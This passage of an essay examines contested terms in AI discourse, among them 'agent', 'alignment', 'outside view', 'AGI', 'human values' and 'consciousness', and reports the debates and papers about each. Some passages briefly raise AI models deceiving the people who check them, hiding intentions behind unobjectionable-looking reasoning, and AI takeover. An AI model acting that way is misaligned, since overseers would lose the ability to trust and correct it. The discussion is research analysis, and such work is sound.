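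The author would welcome H being true, because people could then check whether they agreed with a model's goal and, if they did, largely trust it to pursue that goal in new situations. Several commenters found this too hopeful. One replied that an agent has a reason to deceive the people checking it, while a non-agent probably doesn't. Another said that reading a goal from inside a neural network may be about as hard as understanding the network in any other way. The author agreed that the argument was oversimplified, but still expected goals to be easier to understand than a strange system we have no vocabulary to describe.

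Another commenter asked why some researchers try to avoid building agents. The author suggested that, if H is true, researchers could penalise agent-like designs during the search to avoid models that are competent in dangerously many situations. But the penalty could also change which models pass, leaving ones that are just as broadly competent but "look a lot weirder". Similarly, in Davis's example of job titles, a grand title stopped being good evidence of high pay once employers began to hand out titles for another reason.

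The post still relies partly on the idea of agency. It defines a malign failure as one in which the model generalises "competently", and it is hard to explain what makes the garbage robot competent and not merely destructive without mentioning something it achieves. Even so, the exercise changes the argument, because someone who says that advanced AI will have goals now has to explain why the search would select models that have them.

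### "Policy" in place of "agent"

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the word "agent" has already misled people about which training methods produce goal-directed systems. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and researchers conventionally call the resulting system an "agent". In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), Turner recommends "policy", the standard term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, given what the system observes. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the outputs are possible next pieces of text. The word "policy" doesn't imply that the system plans ahead or has goals. Turner says that calling it an agent before anyone has checked is like a detective calling a suspect "criminal".

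Turner used to believe that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and that other training does not. He began to suspect that this belief came from the vocabulary. Researchers were already calling trained systems "agents" by 1995, long before anybody could have studied what modern neural networks learn. The evidence he found for the belief was mostly weak. People use reinforcement learning for games and robots, which seem to require goal-directed behaviour, and animal brains appear to learn in a similar way. He still leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning can combine a model's existing abilities to pursue goals, but he warns that a model trained without it could also seek power.

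One commenter made a better case for the old belief without relying on the word "agent". A model that learns to predict text gets detailed feedback on every output. In reinforcement learning, the reward may come only after a long series of actions, so the model has to learn useful intermediate steps toward it, and internal goals could help with that. Experiments could test this claim about training, and it might be true even though the word "agent" was never evidence for it.

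Other commenters objected to replacing "agent" with "policy". AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, chooses its moves by combining a "policy network" with a search through possible continuations, so calling the whole program a "policy" could confuse people. In some experiments several agents share a single policy, so the two words aren't interchangeable there. One commenter preferred to keep "agent" and say, when it mattered, that an agent doesn't necessarily plan ahead, because changing an established term takes a lot of effort. Turner answered that individual readers could switch without waiting for anyone else, and that he had done so for a month with no trouble making himself understood.

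Turner's related proposal to say "reinforcement" instead of "reward" was harder to apply. He dislikes "reward" because it suggests something pleasant that the system will seek. But a commenter who tried the substitution got stuck on negative rewards, because psychologists already use "negative reinforcement" for strengthening a behaviour by taking something unpleasant away, which is nearly the opposite of a negative reward. Turner agreed that "reward" was hard to avoid in that case.

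A more modest approach is to keep the word "agency" and specify what is unclear about it. *"We are confused about agency"* compares agency to life, which also takes many forms and works through many mechanisms. It denies that we are confused about agency as a whole and advises researchers to name the particular confusions they want to resolve, preferably ones that matter for AI safety.

### What "alignment" covers

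According to Bensinger, MIRI introduced the term "AI alignment" with the computer scientist Stuart Russell because it wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving machines good values. MIRI meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and getting it to do what people intend. Russell, and later Christiano, advocated a narrower meaning about the system's own goals or intentions. Bensinger blames MIRI for failing to agree on a meaning with Russell at the time. He no longer expects everyone to agree on one, and recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters.

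The definition of alignment matters when an AI system would like to kill everyone but can't get away with it. Someone in the same discussion thought it absurd to call such a system aligned. Bensinger replied that we call Russia and China "aligned" without supposing that either cares about the other as much as about itself. Methods that keep a hostile system under control can count as alignment research if alignment is about outcomes, but not if it is about intentions. People who stop arguing over the label still have to decide how long those methods would work against a system that keeps getting more capable.

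Roko's *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* divides the word differently. "Aimability" means getting an AI system to do what its developer, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. Roko ran some Twitter polls and reported that people were "relatively evenly split" over which of these "alignment" meant. The post gives no figures, and people who answer Twitter polls may not be typical of AI researchers, but even a lopsided split would cause confusion. For example, some people claim that powerful AI will be good for the world if we solve alignment. This is almost true by definition if alignment includes choosing good goals. If it means only aimability, whether the claim is true depends on who gives the instructions.

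Roko also blames the missing word for a research bias toward technical work on aimability, which produces measurable improvements and publishable papers. The question of which goals to choose has had no accepted name and has received less attention. In Roko's view, the two are as separate as designing a car's engine and deciding where to drive.

In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, Grietzer (2024) doubts that the two are so separate. Some goals might be easy to give a system with one training method and very hard with another, so a decision about how to aim an AI could limit what anyone can aim it at. If so, Roko's two words are clearer than "alignment", but they make it easy to assume that the two problems are independent, which nobody has shown.

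Grietzer counts six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including avoiding an AI takeover, making AI reasoning intelligible and making systems good at the tasks people set them. Many mainstream researchers consider progress on tasks to be alignment work, while researchers who worry about takeover often dismiss it as ordinary AI development labelled as safety work. Grietzer wants both groups to explain how they think progress on tasks affects the risk of takeover. They can disagree about that without first agreeing on what "alignment" should mean.

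*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reduces the list to three ideals, distinguished by what people are trying to align and with what. "Task reliability" means aligning a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. "Social judiciousness" means aligning AI systems, as people use them in practice, with some standard of what is good for society. "Takeover avoidance" means aligning what a future, very powerful system is trying to bring about with outcomes in which it doesn't seize control.

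Jha and colleagues argue that progress toward one ideal can be a setback for another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers wanted and still make users addicted or more polarised. Training a language model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable improves its visible behaviour, but may teach it to hide its intentions. Reducing a language model's false statements makes it more reliable and limits misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable, and perhaps better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

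The paper concludes that no single ideal can unify the three because some actions serve one and undermine another, but this doesn't follow. Safety and low fuel consumption can conflict in the design of a car, yet people want both from a good car, and "aligned" could be a broad term of the same kind. The paper also doesn't measure how often the conflicts arise. It leaves open how much reducing false statements increases the abilities a model would need for scheming, and it accepts that some methods, such as filtering the training data, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness with little loss of task reliability.

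The distinctions are still useful in an argument about whether to make models more accurate. Two people who both say they favour "alignment" may not see why they disagree. According to Jha and colleagues, almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it implausible. The two can therefore argue about how likely a takeover is and whether greater accuracy would make it more likely. As in the O.J. Simpson case, a factual disagreement remains once the disputed word is gone.

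The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but, as the paper points out, does not separate the three ideals when it discusses audits. Checking for demographic bias requires different methods from checking whether a system can copy itself without human help, so a law that just requires an "alignment" audit could lead to the wrong one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, would also ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. Finding that a system follows its owner's instructions perfectly does not show whether it is good for anyone else.

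These writers disagree about whether to keep the word "alignment". Roko suspects it is beyond saving and would rather talk about "aimability" and "goalcraft". Jha and colleagues would keep it, but ask researchers who use it to specify what they are aligning and with what.

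## Giving up a word for good: "outside view", "AGI" and the objections

Roko's wish to stop saying "alignment" goes further than Yudkowsky's technique, in which people give up a word only until the discussion ends. Retiring a word is permanent, and it works only if other people stop using the word too, including those who never had trouble with it. Retirement therefore needs a stronger case than tabooing a word for an hour, which one confusing conversation is enough to justify. Before a word is retired, someone should show that it often misleads people and that they could say what they need to say without it.

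### "Outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, tried to make that case against a phrase popular among people who forecast AI. "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which estimates how likely something is from how often it happened in similar cases. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, someone using the outside view looks at how long other kitchen renovations took and ignores the details of this one, while someone using the inside view adds up the time for each step in the plan. Studies have found the outside view more accurate in various circumstances, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, advises people to start from it and then adjust.

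Kokotajlo drew on his memory of hundreds of conversations to list other things that people called the outside view. They included extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys or markets, averaging several methods by intuition, adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He made a similar list for "inside view". The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI will transform the world was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class.

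Kokotajlo thought every method on the lists was sometimes appropriate. His main complaint was that the weaker ones gained undeserved credibility by sharing a name with reference class forecasting. When people told him something was unlikely "on the outside view", he had to ask what they meant. Some had a reference class and a dataset, while others just found the idea weird. This is equivocation, because the studies support the outside view in one sense and the second group uses the term in another.

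He recommended that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" altogether, though he had considered asking everyone to return to the original meaning. He offered 14 more specific terms as replacements, including "reference class forecasting", "deference", "intuition" and "wild guess".

Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He predicted that people who took the advice would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". In his view, the attraction is that they can choose a few past events that all turned out the way they want, declare that the new event belongs with them, and claim to be doing what Tetlock's best forecasters do. He proposed treating an argument as only an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other. The studies had people predict another case of exactly the same kind, such as how late they would be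 with this year's Christmas presents, given how late they had been in earlier years.

Yudkowsky is probably right that a new name would not remove the temptation. Hearing "reference class forecasting" may at least prompt people to ask which class the speaker used and how many cases it contains. But his rule is a membership test, and people could have applied it just as well to the old phrase. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added a note to his essay saying that reference classes must meet a higher standard than analogies.

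Alex Altair, who later reviewed the essay on LessWrong, objected to making the taboo permanent. According to Altair, people taboo a word to remember why they formed the concept and then see whether breaking it down helps them reason, and they were never supposed to give the word up. People also misuse "truth" and "entropy", but nobody proposes abandoning those words. Altair found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful for making predictions, and recommended only that speakers consider being more specific and that listeners consider asking them to be.

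Other readers tried to say what the distinction is. One suggested that outside views look at patterns and inside views look at mechanisms. Another argued that even being suspicious of weird ideas is a kind of reference class forecasting. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the US government can treat cancer with entangled particles but that politicians are hoarding them, you can reject it without knowing any physics, because nearly all strange claims on flyers are false. A third reader had only ever understood "outside view" to mean reference class forecasting or extending a trend. Kokotajlo answered that you can stretch "reference class forecasting" to cover quite a lot of things, but that you can do the same with "modelling" or "logical deduction".

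The distinction between patterns and mechanisms seems real, so Altair has a point. But Kokotajlo's listeners mostly wanted to know how far to trust a forecast, and "outside view" is a poor guide to that if it covers both a dataset and a hunch. By the essays' test for a useful word, the term could be worth keeping to mark Altair's distinction even if it is useless for judging forecasts.

Kokotajlo called Altair's milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He thought the disagreement depended partly on what happens in practice. Altair remembered the slogan "taboo outside view" making conversations worse, but other people had told Kokotajlo that it helped. Another user had never seen anyone use it. Kokotajlo suggested that they would ideally poll the community.

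### "AGI" from a distance and up close

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that people should move on from "AGI". She thinks it used to be a good term. It dates from the early 2000s, when every AI system was "narrow" and could do only one thing, such as filter spam or recognise postcodes. "AGI" pointed toward something much more capable and general.

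Definitions of AGI differ a great deal. OpenAI has defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it in terms of learning new skills efficiently. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel require a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. While all existing systems were far from AGI, these differences hardly mattered, just as "drive toward London" is a good enough instruction a hundred miles away but no help to a driver who has reached the suburbs and needs an address.

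AI abilities turned out to be "jagged", with systems very good at some things and poor at others. If AI had instead progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, systems would have met all the definitions of "AGI" at about the same time, and the definitions might still have been interchangeable. People expected doing valuable work, learning quickly and acting independently to go together in machines because they do in humans, forming what the 2008 essays call a cluster. Now that some systems meet one definition and fail another, hearing that a system is "AGI" tells you little about what else it can do. Toner dates the failure to 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT was clearly general but not at a human level in most ways.

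She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Australian specialists responded in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), but such a claim is hard to dispute until someone defines the term.

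Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term, and points out that OpenAI and Microsoft once made it a key part of a contract even though they could not agree on what it meant. A reader of Toner's essay suspected that some people adjust the definition so they can claim to have met it. If so, Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since people with something to sell could also adjust the definition of whatever word replaces "AGI".

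Toner would have people replace "AGI" according to what they wanted it for. Some use it to predict that everything will change at a certain point. She asks them to name the point and explain why it matters, and suggests four possibilities:

- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, with AI systems rapidly building better ones;
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
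- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips and so could dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

These events could happen years apart, and someone could expect one but not another. The fourth replaces "AGI" with "conscious", which is hardly easier to define.

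Other people say "AGI" to mean that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests that they instead say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", a loose name for AI that greatly surpasses people in most respects, if not every one. She admits that "superintelligence" is fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful.

The LessWrong user who shared her essay there agreed with her about "AGI" but argued that superintelligence is not far away in areas where a computer can check the answers. AI systems can improve by using more computation while they work on a problem, especially in those areas. By Toner's reasoning, "superintelligence" would then start to fail as "AGI" did, because some systems would be superintelligent at checkable tasks but not at others. Any word for a distant goal may eventually stop being useful,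 because the differences between its definitions begin to matter as people get close to the goal.

### What forecasters say instead

The same LessWrong user praised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, for moving away from "AGI", which it has only partly done. The group's main forecasts use three other milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the third milestone, "ASI" or artificial superintelligence, as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

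In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Because they were using the same definition, the two-year gap was a real disagreement about the future. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simple way to calculate a date from three estimates, so anyone who doubts the date can say which estimate they think is wrong. In August Kokotajlo estimated that u, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to u = 20, and that u − 1 was doubling every five months. To get from 1 to 19, u − 1 has to double log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 times, which takes about 21 months.

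TED-AI is a weaker replacement because the group's definition of it contains the phrases "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all". Toner quotes Cotra's complaint that people interpret phrases like these in massively different ways.

The group has not retired "AGI" either. In April and August it used the word in plots of how its forecasts had changed, with a note that "AGI" there means TED-AI. It also writes about "AGI companies", even in its definition of an Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project's blog uses the line "Preparing for a world with AGI". This looks like a sensible compromise. A chart that goes back several years needs a label for what people were forecasting at the time, and readers can look up what the label means. A slogan doesn't need an exact definition.

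### Taking away other people's words

In *Expressive Vocabulary* (2018), Alicorn says nobody should strike a word from other people's vocabulary "without suitable replacement". If a friend won't buy a dip because it is "full of chemicals", you could reasonably doubt that the ingredients do any harm, or ask whether the friend is allergic to something. But Alicorn objects to the reply that everything is technically a chemical, because you know perfectly well what the friend means and English has no better word for it. "Toxins" leaves out harmless dyes, and "additives" includes added sugar.

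Alicorn requires a replacement to be at least as good as the old word in every respect, as judged by the person who would use it. That person may reject it for being one syllable longer, for sounding ugly, or because of a vague feeling that somebody is trying to control them. "Reference class forecasting" is four syllables longer than "outside view", so it would fail. This standard is so high that hardly any word could be retired without its users' consent.

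A reader answered that "natural" is too vague when people apply it to food, because he could not tell where they drew the line between boiled tea leaves and industrial products. Alicorn replied that people understand "the music is loud" without a figure in decibels. Someone who knows which spectrum a word refers to can often understand it without a dividing line.

This is close to Toner's reason for thinking that "AGI" once worked, and it suggests that Alicorn's objection applies when someone only pretends not to understand a word, like the person who lectures a friend about chemicals. Kokotajlo says that he really did not know what people were doing when they took the "outside view", and the people arguing over whether AGI has arrived are not even using the same spectrum. Alicorn also does not object to offering someone a better word. The rule is a stronger argument against shaming people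 who keep the old word, which is a danger once a community has decided to drop it.

### Words that are vague on purpose

*Don't use the phrase "human values"* argues that the phrase blurs what people want with what is morally good, and doesn't specify which humans. The phrase can also hide an assumption that everyone would agree after enough thought. The post recommends talking about someone's preferences or about moral goodness instead, and arguing openly for any connection between them.

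A reply, later expanded into *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, gives two reasons for keeping the phrase. The first is that newcomers to AI alignment want to argue about which values an AI should have, but the author thinks the hard part is getting it to pursue any chosen goal. The author compares this to a committee planning a nuclear power plant that spends most of its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone has an opinion about that. If each listener can read their own favourite goal into "human values", the conversation can move on.

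The critic answered that readers won't know the vagueness is deliberate, and proposed "alignment target" or "developer's goal". The defender agreed to a significant extent and already preferred such terms where they fit. These terms are better because they leave the goal open without suggesting that it is good or that humanity shares it. The defence also works only if people can put off choosing the goal, and Grietzer suspects that how developers train a system may limit which goals they can give it.

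The second reason is harder to answer. Sometimes the defender uses "human values" as a placeholder for something in human minds that is not quite preferences, morals, goals or emotions, and that nobody yet understands well enough to define. Insisting on an exact replacement would force the defender to choose a wrong one. PK's questions about "Friendly AI" ran into a similar problem. In both cases, the term can stay undefined indefinitely without anyone noticing, so it helps if the speaker admits that it is a placeholder.

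### "Consciousness" and the alliance around it

Vagueness can also hold a group together. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, argues that people agree that consciousness is valuable partly because they mean different things by it, each referring to some inner experience of their own that they value. He calls such a group a "conflationary alliance", which is larger because its members conflate several concepts. If they said exactly what they meant, the alliance might split into smaller groups, so they have a reason to resist clarification. Critch thinks this resistance may be deliberate or habitual.

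His evidence comes from long, informal conversations between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics in AI, mathematics and cognitive science. He asked people whether they were conscious and how they could tell, and in effect had them taboo "consciousness". If they answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe the process in their minds instead, and often had to repeat the request two to five times.

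Critch remembers about 30 of these conversations and 17 different answers, each given by at most about three people. The answers included the ability to examine one's own thoughts, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, knowing where one's limbs are, and being awake. When he told people what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised.

He took few notes and says he should have done a proper study. More seriously, critics found that he had ruled out the words that express what most people have in common. Someone who means "there is something it is like to be me" but isn't allowed to say so has to describe a particular feature of that experience, so two people with the same concept could pick different features.

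Chalmers's idea of bedrock concepts explains why this objection is hard to dismiss. If "conscious" expresses a bedrock concept, people who try to put it in other words will give scattered answers even when they all mean the same thing. Critch's conversations can't show whether the answers are scattered for this reason or because people mean different things. The surprise he reports does fit the finding of Marti and colleagues that people overestimate how many others share their judgements.

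Even if Critch is right about the alliance, that doesn't mean people should break it up. Two people who oppose cruelty to pigs for different reasons can campaign together without settling what consciousness is. But someone who values pleasure and pain and someone who values self-examination could both say that conscious beings deserve protection and still disagree about a new case, such as a chatbot. In a later post, Critch estimated that chatbots have at least 8 of his 17 kinds of consciousness, so whether a chatbot qualifies could well depend on which kind each person has in mind.

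### Whether any of this helps

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of whether tabooing or retiring words improves discussion. Marti and colleagues did not test a remedy. Kokotajlo's poll seems never to have taken place, and it would have measured only opinions. Critch reports that conversations usually go better when he asks people to talk about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence" instead of consciousness. Turner had no trouble during his month of saying "policy". But both men were judging their own proposals, and neither compared his conversations with similar ones that used the old word.

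An experiment on tabooing would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree about a question and randomly assign each pair to taboo the main word, define it, or just talk. Afterwards, each person would state the other's view to them, and the other would judge whether it was accurate. This would test Yudkowsky's claim that tabooing a word works better than defining it. Retiring a word is harder to test because a whole community has to take part. But researchers could give people the same forecast worded with either "AGI" or "Automated Coder", ask what they expect to see if it comes true, and compare how much each group agrees among themselves.
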